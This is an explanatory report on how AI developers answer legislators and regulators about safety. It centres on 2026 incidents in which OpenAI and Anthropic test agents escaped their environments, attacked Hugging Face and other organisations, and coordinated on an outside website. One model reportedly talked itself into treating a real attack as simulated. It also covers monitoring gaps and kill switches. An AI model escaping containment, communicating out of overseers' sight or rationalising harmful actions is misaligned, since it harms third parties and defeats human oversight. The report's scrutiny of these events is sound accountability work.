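# How AI companies answer governments about safety, and how they can be held to what they say

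## Who can question an AI company about safety, and what can they compel?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and governments get most of what they know about the dangers of those systems from these companies. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, compete with them. All of them train models, which are large programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can now write, program and carry out long tasks on their own. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own threshold, so a model can count as "frontier" under one law but not another.

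Frontier developers commonly publish two kinds of safety document, and they decide what to include in each. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, also called a model card, is released with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

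### Publishing is not the same as answering

Documents like these provide transparency by letting people outside the company see information about a model, a test or an incident. Accountability requires more. Mark Bovens gave the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describing it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about officials and agencies in the European Union, but his definition can also apply to a company.

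Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and holds that this possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences do not have to come from the body that asks the questions. An ombudsman or an audit office can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

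Even an honest and detailed system card fails this test, because no particular body receives it with the right to ask follow-up questions. Lawmakers can question a company by letter and publicly condemn a poor reply. A company that doesn't answer can face more serious consequences from some questioners than from others.

### A letter from the minority

On 10 August 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives, then the minority party, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that models under test had got into outside computer systems. According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026), 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI, which contained 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. Twenty-two members signed the letter to Anthropic.

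The deadline had no legal force. As Rapallo (2026) explains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, a request for documents or testimony is not binding without a subpoena, whether it comes from a powerful committee chair or a first-term member of the minority. Many chairs can issue a subpoena on their own authority, but a minority member has to propose one in committee and needs votes from the majority to pass it. Rapallo concedes that such a proposal is unlikely to pass, but if it does, the subpoena binds its recipient even if the chair voted against it.

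The standing of letters from individual members of Congress has long been disputed, though the dispute concerns letters to government agencies more than letters to companies. The Justice Department's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) argued that individual members had no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee had delegated it. Charles Grassley, a senior senator from the president's own party, objected and held up a nomination until the administration softened its position. A second opinion in 2019 told agencies that they could give such requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration". Even on Grassley's view, a member's letter did not have the force of a subpoena. The one statute that lets a small group of committee members demand information, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight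 Manual* (2026), applies only to executive agencies.

Companies often answer without being compelled to. Rapallo points out that Congress gets most of its information voluntarily, and cites a House committee's two-year investigation of drug prices that collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena. That example makes the minority letter of August 2026 look somewhat stronger than it was, because the committee could have compelled answers and the letter's signatories could not. Their leverage came from public attention and the possibility that the minority would one day become the majority.

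The same Democrats also wrote to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings at which the chief executives would testify under oath. They had to ask because the minority cannot convene a hearing. The Next Web noted that on 3 August the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. That request was also voluntary, but the committee has the power to compel testimony.

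### An invitation, and the witness who stays away

An invitation to testify puts more pressure on a company than a letter does, because an absence is visible, but the company can still decline. In early 2025, two committees of the British House of Commons held a joint session on government proposals to let AI companies train models on copyrighted material. They invited Google and OpenAI, and both declined, saying that the government's consultation was still open, as Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI* reported.

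The subject was copyright, but a company could give the same reply to a safety inquiry. A consultation is a formal channel, and a company may reasonably want to finish its written position before MPs question it on a draft. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, followed up with four questions. She asked to see what the companies told the consultation, whether or not they planned to publish it, and gave them until 2 April. She also asked them to send someone to any future public session. These were again requests. Meanwhile, the committees had sent ministers their recommendations, including "practical measures" on training data transparency, after a session in which two of the companies most affected had not spoken.

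On paper, the committees could have insisted. A select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department or a subject, has the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees ask informally first and issue a formal summons only if that fails. If the witness still refuses, the committee can ask the whole House to order attendance, and the House can find a person who defies that order in contempt of Parliament.

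The House of Commons can do little to enforce a select committee's summons. In evidence published by its Committee of Privileges as *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019), officials said that the House last imprisoned anyone in 1880 and had not fined anyone since about 1660. They doubted that the police would now carry out a warrant from the Speaker. John Benger, then the Clerk of the House, thought the language of summonses misleading because what it really means is "we will publish a criticism of you".

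Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused in 2018 and 2019 to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. The House admonished him. Less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser, with a parliamentary pass, as Jones and Ludlam recount in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons, but no government has taken up the proposal. The penalty for lying to a committee is much the same as for refusing to appear. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* describes two witnesses whom the Commons admonished in October 2016 for deliberately misleading a committee, more than four years after MPs had referred the allegations for investigation.

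The power is weaker still when witnesses are abroad, because committees can compel only those who are within the UK, as Hannah White of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains. A committee could therefore summon the British policy director of an American developer, but a chief executive in San Francisco can ignore a summons while outside the UK. This matters a good deal because most of the people who know how a model behaved in testing work in California.

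Even so, witnesses usually attend. Benger put the number at around 3,000 a session, compared with 11 or 12 summonses since 2007. They come because of reputation. In a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair summarises lawyers' advice to rich clients as being that the only question is whether staying away would do more damage than attending. A large company that sells to the public and to government will usually decide to attend, but it may not say much. In January 2025 a representative of the fashion retailer Shein appeared before the Business and Trade Committee, whose chair complained of a "reluctance to answer basic questions" that had bordered on contempt.

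Britain has a stronger instrument, the statutory public inquiry. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a person who ignores an inquiry's notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the High Court can enforce the notice. Jones and Ludlam describe a witness whom police arrested at Manchester airport and took to the Manchester Arena Inquiry to testify. But an inquiry may also be unable to compel witnesses who are abroad. The inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software gave up on hearing the Post Office's former general counsel in person because she lived in Australia. Other inquiry chairs had also thought their power stopped at the border, though TLT's *Can a statutory public inquiry compel an overseas witness* discusses a court case that has since tested whether it does.

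### Oath, subpoena and contempt in Congress

American lawmakers often call for chief executives to testify "under oath", as the August letter to Johnson did. The oath matters less than this suggests, because lying to Congress can be a crime without one. A witness who wilfully lies under oath to a congressional committee about something material commits perjury, provided that a quorum is present at the time (two members on most House committees, one on most Senate ones). A separate law covers unsworn false statements in inquiries authorised by a committee, subcommittee or other office of Congress, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Congressional Research Service interprets that law as covering interviews with committee staff as well as hearings.

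An executive who lies to a congressional committee risks prosecution, whether or not they are under oath. It is less clear whether the law against unsworn false statements covers a written reply to a group of minority members, who act without a committee's authority. Congress cannot bring charges for either offence, but it can refer the matter to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide whether to charge.

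Both laws also require a false statement. An executive who tells a committee that the company takes security extremely seriously has said nothing the committee can check, and risks no liability under either law. A separate obstruction offence covers people who corruptly withhold or conceal information from a committee's inquiry, but it requires an improper purpose, which is hard to infer from vagueness alone.

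Congress can use a subpoena to demand information that a company won't provide voluntarily. The Supreme Court explained the need for this power in 1927, observing that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". In most House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena alone. In the Senate, the chair needs the consent of the senior minority member or a vote, except on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee, where the chair can act without that consent. The subject must fall within the committee's jurisdiction. A company that thinks a subpoena is improper generally cannot sue to block it, and instead has to refuse to comply and make its case when Congress tries to enforce the demand. An executive can decline to give self-incriminating testimony under the Fifth Amendment, but a corporation has no such privilege.

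Congress has two working methods of enforcement, and they do different things. Criminal contempt punishes. The committee reports the refusal, the full House or Senate votes, and the case goes to a federal prosecutor, with up to a year in prison on conviction. The Justice Department maintains that it may decline to proceed, and even a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. A civil suit is the better route to the information itself, because a judge can order the company to comply and punish continued defiance as contempt of court. (Each chamber also has an old power to arrest and detain people on its own authority, which neither has used since the 1930s.)

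These measures are rare. Rapallo counts 23 floor votes on contempt in the two chambers between 1980 and 2022. They have been used against company executives, though. In 2024 the Senate approved a civil action against Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care.

Depositions attract little attention, but they may be the most useful way for a congressional committee to compel answers to technical questions about AI. Committee lawyers question the witness privately, under oath and at length. The Congressional Research Service notes that privacy may encourage candour. It also weakens a company's objection that a full answer would reveal its methods to competitors or attackers. A deposition also lets the committee question an engineer who read the logs, rather than an executive who saw a summary. In the Congress that began in 2025, every standing House committee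 except Rules has had the power to compel depositions.

### Regulators and attorneys general

Regulators and attorneys general (the chief legal officers of the US states) investigate whether a company has broken a specific law, often one against deceiving consumers. In the United States, they usually issue a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents or answer written questions before any lawsuit begins. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand, and the office that issued it can ask a court to enforce it.

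Such an order can reach internal messages, test results and drafts, which nobody wrote for lawmakers to read. The body that reads them can then sue. This comes closer to Bovens's definition than anything a minority member can do, because the same authority asks the questions and can start the process of imposing consequences. But investigators often keep what they collect confidential, so legislators and voters may learn little until there is a lawsuit or a settlement.

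Attorneys general do not always send orders of this kind. The Next Web reported that after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve every record of the incident. Preservation keeps the evidence available for a later order but does not give investigators access to it. Authorities have begun to use compulsory powers in the industry, however. SpaceXAI has received a subpoena, Alabama has issued another, and the European Commission has its own powers over developers under the EU's AI Act.

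### Five kinds of reply

A company's reply to a question takes one of five forms, whatever power the questioner has to compel an answer. The reply to each question is labeled separately, because a company can answer the first question in a letter fully and ignore the second. The label describes only what the questioner received, so a direct answer may be false and a refusal may be justified. A reply that offers generalities instead of the requested fact counts as redirection. Redirections and refusals are both non-answers because neither supplies the requested information.

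The invented examples below all respond to the question "How many times last year did one of your models get out of its test environment?"

| Reply | What the company does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Supplies the information requested | "Four times, on the dates in the attached list." |
| Partial | Supplies some of it and leaves a gap | "More than once; the most serious case was in March." |
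| Redirected | Answers a different or more general question | "We invest heavily in secure testing and improve it constantly." |
| Refused | Declines openly, with or without a reason | "We cannot give a figure while our investigation continues." |
| Absent | Sends no reply, or no witness | The deadline passes and the committee has heard nothing. |

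## What did OpenAI and Anthropic tell Congress about their 2026 test escapes?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic reported three incidents, each at a different unnamed organisation.

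Neither company caught its agents in time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found the three incidents, Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

OpenAI said little more at first. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, sidestepped journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day a spokesperson promised to publish a technical report once the review was complete, but gave no date.

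### Forty questions and two weeks to answer them

The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August wanted far more than the briefing that the House Homeland Security Committee had requested. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led both letters. The letter to OpenAI contains 23 questions (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), and the letter to Anthropic contains 17 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Everyone who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI letter. Some counts of the signatories are one lower because a press release, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), counts the members Casar led but not Casar himself.

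The first question to OpenAI alone had eight parts, ranging from when the test began to what data the models kept. Most of the questions were about incidents the companies had already made public, but a few went further. The lawmakers asked both companies how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. They also asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test started.

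Each letter ended with a question about what the company still did not know. The question was shrewd because a company could answer it directly by admitting ignorance.

The lawmakers also asked both companies to release their logs, the detailed records of what the agents did.

### A punctual reply and a late one

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline, 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, the date Casar (2026) gave when he wrote back to the company on 2 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates OpenAI's letter to 2 September, but that was the day Casar's office publicised it.

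The extra week may have made OpenAI's answer more useful. On 26 August the company published the technical report it had promised in July, so it could refer lawmakers to finished work. Anthropic met the deadline while it was still investigating. A week later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described the company's in-depth analysis as under way.

Reuters reviewed OpenAI's letter, and The Indian Express published its account as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. OpenAI told the lawmakers that it would monitor more closely which tools its systems use and what steps they take. It said it had also made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, and that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". For now, people decide whether to shut a system down. The Next Web explains that automated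 alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On many other matters, OpenAI referred the lawmakers to existing material, including a conference presentation, its own report, and reports by outside researchers and by Hugging Face.

Anthropic's reply contained some unflattering facts. The company said the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, and that it began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

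On 2 September Casar called both replies "insufficient" and set a new deadline of 15 September. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the congressman's office acknowledged that both companies had supplied "some information". Casar (2026) told Anthropic that it had failed to answer most of the questions fully. In his letter to OpenAI, he listed nine matters that were still open but did not say that most of the questions lacked full answers.

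### Six requests and what came back

The table applies the five labels to six of the requests. It relies on what Casar quoted or described from the two replies and on Reuters' account of OpenAI's. Casar was dissatisfied with the replies and had little reason to quote satisfactory answers, so the table probably makes them look worse than they were.

| Request | Company | What it supplied | Label |
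|---|---|---|---|
| When did you learn of the incidents, and was it only after OpenAI's disclosure? | Anthropic | The date its review began, 23 July, two days after that disclosure | Direct |
| What are you doing to prevent a recurrence, and do you commit to safeguards that guarantee there will be none? | OpenAI | Several new measures, but nothing on the guarantee | Partial |
| About how many times have these models, or others in the same family, reached the open internet without permission? | OpenAI | A footnote mentioning "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", with no count | Partial |
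| Did you test the models' stated beliefs by any method other than reading transcripts? | Anthropic | Confirmation that it ran follow-up experiments, with few results | Partial |
| Will you publicly release the logs? | OpenAI | References to published reports and outside assessments | Redirected |
| How many times in the past year did an internally deployed model act outside its boundary? | Both | No figure from either company | Absent |

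Some of Casar's complaints were unfair. In the second letter to Anthropic, Casar restated "question 4" as asking whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, but the original had asked whether anyone had warned the company that it was at risk. Casar also faulted Anthropic for not saying which period and models its review of 141,006 test runs covered, although the August letter never mentioned those runs. Casar criticized OpenAI because the published reports described the models' task instructions without reproducing them, but a detailed description comes close to what the lawmakers had requested.

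The missing count of boundary violations is harder to excuse. A count would help show whether the incidents disclosed in July were rare accidents or examples of a common problem. The companies did have grounds for caution, because the question covered everything from escaping a test environment to a model changing its own permissions, and the total would depend heavily on what a company chose to count. But either company could have explained that and then listed the serious cases. If it kept no such records, that would also have been worth telling Congress.

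The request for a guarantee was weaker, because no company could support a promise that a complex system will never fail again. The companies could still have answered honestly that they could reduce the risk but not eliminate it. According to Casar, neither company addressed the request or said whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before better safeguards existed.

### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

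The most technical exchange concerned why Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations. Anthropic attributed the incidents to operational failures, meaning faults in how people had set up and run the tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they believed the real systems they reached were simulated. Anthropic's published evidence that they believed this appeared to be the models' written reasoning.

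In question 16 the lawmakers challenged this evidence with Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the belief in some other way, such as rerunning the tests under different conditions. The answer matters because properly sealed test environments would remove much of the danger if the models really were mistaken, but otherwise the fault was in the models and could show up again wherever people used them.

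Anthropic replied that it had run follow-up experiments, including some designed to test the models' beliefs. It also disclosed that Mythos 5, one of the three models, had correctly identified in its reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

This fits either account, since a model can consider the right answer and still settle on the wrong one, but Casar treated it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation. The experiments might show which account is right, so their results were the most valuable thing missing from Anthropic's reply. Strictly speaking, the company had answered the question, because the lawmakers had asked only whether it ran such tests, but they would have done better to ask for the results too.

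Anthropic also told Congress that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". This is a safety claim, a company's statement that a model, safeguard or procedure keeps a risk acceptably low. It is plausible, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. But Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check the claim without the logs. The claim is also little reassurance about future tests, because developers will again want to switch those safeguards off.

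### Neither company released its logs

OpenAI showed records to some outsiders but did not give lawmakers the same access. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's letter to lawmakers did not include a log of the hack. Casar told both OpenAI and Anthropic that they had failed to release their logs, and he rejected the idea that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" amounted to public release.

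In their August letters, the lawmakers asked for the full logs to be made public and didn't offer to receive them in confidence, which made the request easier to decline. There is a good case against publishing a full record of a successful break-in, because it could help other attackers repeat it and might also expose the victim's data. That objection is much weaker against releasing a redacted version or letting committee staff with security clearances read the original.

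### "An extensive investigation"

When senators questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach in September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened", as quoted in Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI deserves credit for the reports that it and its outside assessors published in August, which contained embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered alone. The agents had first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet on 26 May. Around then an internal team noticed them communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued both times. Much of Casar's second letter is criticism based on these disclosures.

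But OpenAI's defence only works for questions about what happened at Hugging Face, not for those about the company's wider record, because a report on one incident, however detailed, doesn't show how many others there were. Casar listed several questions that the published material left open. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and OpenAI had not confirmed or denied this in any document. The company also had not explained how it classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, or named any government agency or police force with which it had shared information.

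Anthropic could point out that it had searched for incidents itself and reported ones that nobody had accused it of. It had also agreed to an independent review by METR. Its three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000, but that rate means little without knowing how many of the runs gave a model any route to the internet. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a report as thorough as OpenAI's and to give a date for it.

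### Three senators write to OpenAI

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent OpenAI seven questions in a letter of 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He first addressed the gap in OpenAI's account, asking for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He cited an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

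Blumenthal also raised a discovery that came to light after OpenAI's disclosures. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate with one another. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. Blumenthal asked when the company found out and why it had said nothing. The footnote in OpenAI's reply to the House about "activities in May and June" may refer to this episode, but it gave too little detail for a reader to know that.

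In the letter, Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Another question was whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. He asked for this instead of sending a list of questions. With that access, the agencies' technical staff could form their own view without relying on the company's description.

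Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, sent the most demanding letter. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported his investigation on 10 September. He had sent Altman 16 detailed questions and a request for records, all due on 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour, and asked who had made that decision and why.

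Hawley asked for documents as well as answers. According to MeriTalk, he requested internal policies, communications, source code, logs, and the agreements governing the outside assessors' work. Such records can show what employees knew before anyone had prepared a public explanation. The logs would go to his subcommittee, so part of the objection to publishing them does not apply. His letter was a request, but his party controls the Senate, and Rand Paul, who chairs the full Homeland Security Committee, could back it with a subpoena. OpenAI therefore had more reason to take this letter seriously than the one from 29 House Democrats.

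While it faced these demands, OpenAI was asking Congress to require incident reporting. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI wanted national safety requirements that included testing standards and independent assessments along with incident reporting. Supporting such a law while withholding a count of incidents is not necessarily hypocritical, because the first company to publish its full record looks worse than rivals that publish nothing, and a law would remove that disadvantage.

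### The hearing without a company witness

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation to appear. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only on Friday, five days before the hearing. It added that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

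Five days is short notice for a chief executive to prepare sworn testimony during an open investigation, but it is a weaker reason for the company to send no witness at all. The private meetings may have been frank, and some members may have learned more in them than they would have at a televised hearing. But the meetings left no public record that anyone can later compare with the facts. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Democrats had asked to arrange public testimony, met privately with AI executives.

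The subcommittee therefore heard about OpenAI's agents from people outside the company. The five witnesses were a law professor, an industrial security specialist and the heads of three AI research groups, one of them a former OpenAI researcher. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

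Painter could describe what the agents did because METR had examined their records, but he could not explain why OpenAI's managers let the tests continue, which was one of Hawley's central questions. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. His concern raised the question of how often incidents happen, which both companies had left unanswered in August and nobody in the room could answer.

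Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, while Hawley argued that developers should be liable for the damage their agents cause. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

It is unclear whether the companies met the later deadlines. Casar's second deadline and Blumenthal's had passed by the day of the hearing, and Hawley's was the day after. Neither Roll Call nor Liu mentions a reply to Casar or Blumenthal, but that is only weak evidence that none arrived, because companies can answer members of Congress privately.

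## How did company witnesses answer in New York and London?

OpenAI sent nobody to Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, but five days later one of its executives testified under oath to New York City Council, alongside witnesses from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 13 October the same four companies sent witnesses to a House of Commons committee. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke fairly plainly about what the law should require of them, while Google and Meta were less plain. In New York, none of the four would give a figure for the chance of catastrophe.

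### A subpoena threat brings three companies to New York

*New York City Council subpoenas Musk's SpaceXAI over AI safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, wrote to the heads of five companies between 15 and 17 September and asked them to take part. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic had declined by the 25 September deadline, and Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday 27 September, and Anthropic agreed late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. The fifth company, SpaceXAI, had not replied.

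Stan does not give the companies' reasons for declining. They could reasonably have objected that a company that testifies for one city can expect invitations from many others, and that a city council has no say over how a laboratory in California trains its models. But unlike the House Democrats in August, the council could ask a state court to enforce a subpoena, and it was considering bills that would directly affect the companies' business. One of them, which Menin sponsored, would ban the sale or deployment of AI systems in the city without third-party validation and require every system to have a kill switch, a way for a person to shut it down.

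None of the four companies sent its chief executive to the New York City Council hearing. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google and Meta sent policy directors, Alice Friend and Shane Cahill. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team, as Chen noted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). A red team tests a company's own models for dangerous abilities, so Graham was the company witness most likely to know the test results firsthand.

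### Nobody puts a number on catastrophe

Menin asked each witness to quantify the risk from AI in "the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Izaguirre reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) that Menin called the reply "flippant at best".

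The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported what the other three said. Graham told the council that Anthropic had worked for four years on how to quantify risks, including those from biology and hacking. He called the work intricate and pointed to the company's published reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. Friend said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Cahill said Meta's safety system had several layers and that he did not want to be imprecise. Menin concluded that no company there "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026).

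Dwyer's answer was the most direct of the four, and Menin singled it out for criticism. "I don't know" is a direct answer if OpenAI really has no figure. Friend openly declined and gave a serious reason, although a rough range would not have needed precise probabilities.

Menin had good reason to object to the second half of Dwyer's reply. A lawmaker deciding how strict to be would want to know whether the chance was closer to 1% or 20%, even if both are unacceptable. But treating an admission of ignorance as flippant gives the next witness a reason to answer vaguely.

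### Holding back a model that fails a test

Menin also asked all four to commit, under oath, not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said that its evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments. She also said that OpenAI had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.

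Her reply answered only half of the question. OpenAI would hold back a model that it judged unsafe, but it could still overrule an outside evaluator who had already judged the model unsafe. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, but ABC Color does not quote him, Friend or Cahill as accepting Menin's commitment.

A careful witness could justify refusing to promise under oath that the company would obey any evaluator it had no part in choosing. Such an evaluator might use a bad test or work for a competitor. But that witness could have told the council which evaluators the company would obey.

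Eight days later in London, OpenAI gave a much more concrete answer to a similar concern. Tom Duff Gordon, who heads its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he said, as quoted in LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

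Cancelling a launch is costly, so the example is more convincing than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. It still leaves open whether Menin's second condition is met, because OpenAI made the judgement itself. In its November report, the London committee similarly said that companies across the industry apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

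### Kill switches and liability

Before the New York hearing, Menin said she would ask the companies how a kill switch would work and whether it would be effective, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Press accounts of the hearing do not include the companies' answers, but MPs in London heard replies on the closely related subject of withdrawing a dangerous model.

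Menin also asked the New York witnesses who would be legally responsible if a model caused serious financial harm or death, and Ya Libnan reports that she did not get direct answers. Friend did tell the council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That is reassuring about fraud or theft, but it does not settle who is liable when a developer, the business that deployed its model and the person using it blame one another.

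### Ten questions for London

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave its witnesses more warning. On 22 September it published letters to the four companies with ten questions, three of which appear in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The committee asked whether the law should require safety testing before release or leave companies to decide which models need it. It also asked whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing. Finally, it asked what would stop competition from causing a "race to the bottom" in safety.

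Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the letters also covered executives' personal responsibility for the releases they approve, and access to models and training data for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee also wanted written responses before the hearing.

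Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, who heads its policy work in the same region as Duff Gordon, gave the plainest answer on binding law. He said the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious, saying that some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. Dwyer had taken much the same position in New York.

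Asked directly about a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors and so was not starting from scratch. Infobae reports that neither would endorse the position OpenAI and Anthropic had taken.

Both men could have given a clear "no" or "not yet" and defended it. Larter could have argued that a law passed before anyone agrees how to measure danger might force companies to use bad tests for years. Sherman could have argued that existing regulators understand medicine or finance better than a new AI regulator would. MPs could then have challenged either argument.

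Google's reply is harder to interpret because Friend had told New York's council that the company supported a "comprehensive" federal framework. The two positions are compatible if the framework would be voluntary, or if Google wants binding rules in the United States but not in Britain. A company can also support federal rules because they might replace state and city ones. A follow-up question asking whether Google wanted the same framework in Britain could have clarified its position.

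Duff Gordon's support for incident reporting also left open which incidents a law should cover. The committee had named several kinds, some of which could happen entirely inside a company. A law that covered only harm to outsiders would miss most of them. In August, the House Democrats had asked OpenAI for a count of internal boundary violations and received none. MPs could ask about that count to find out how broad a law the company would accept.

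### Would they withdraw a dangerous model?

MPs asked what the companies would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would check the warning immediately as a top priority, and could stop training or deploying the model if the company controlled it. Booth-Smith went further and said that Anthropic would take a model off the market if an agency presented convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

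Anthropic would presumably decide what counted as convincing. Both witnesses also volunteered that other companies may run a developer's models on infrastructure the developer does not fully control. This was an unflattering admission to MPs who wanted to hear that somebody could always turn a model off. It also bears on Menin's bill, because a kill switch is of little use if the developer cannot operate it.

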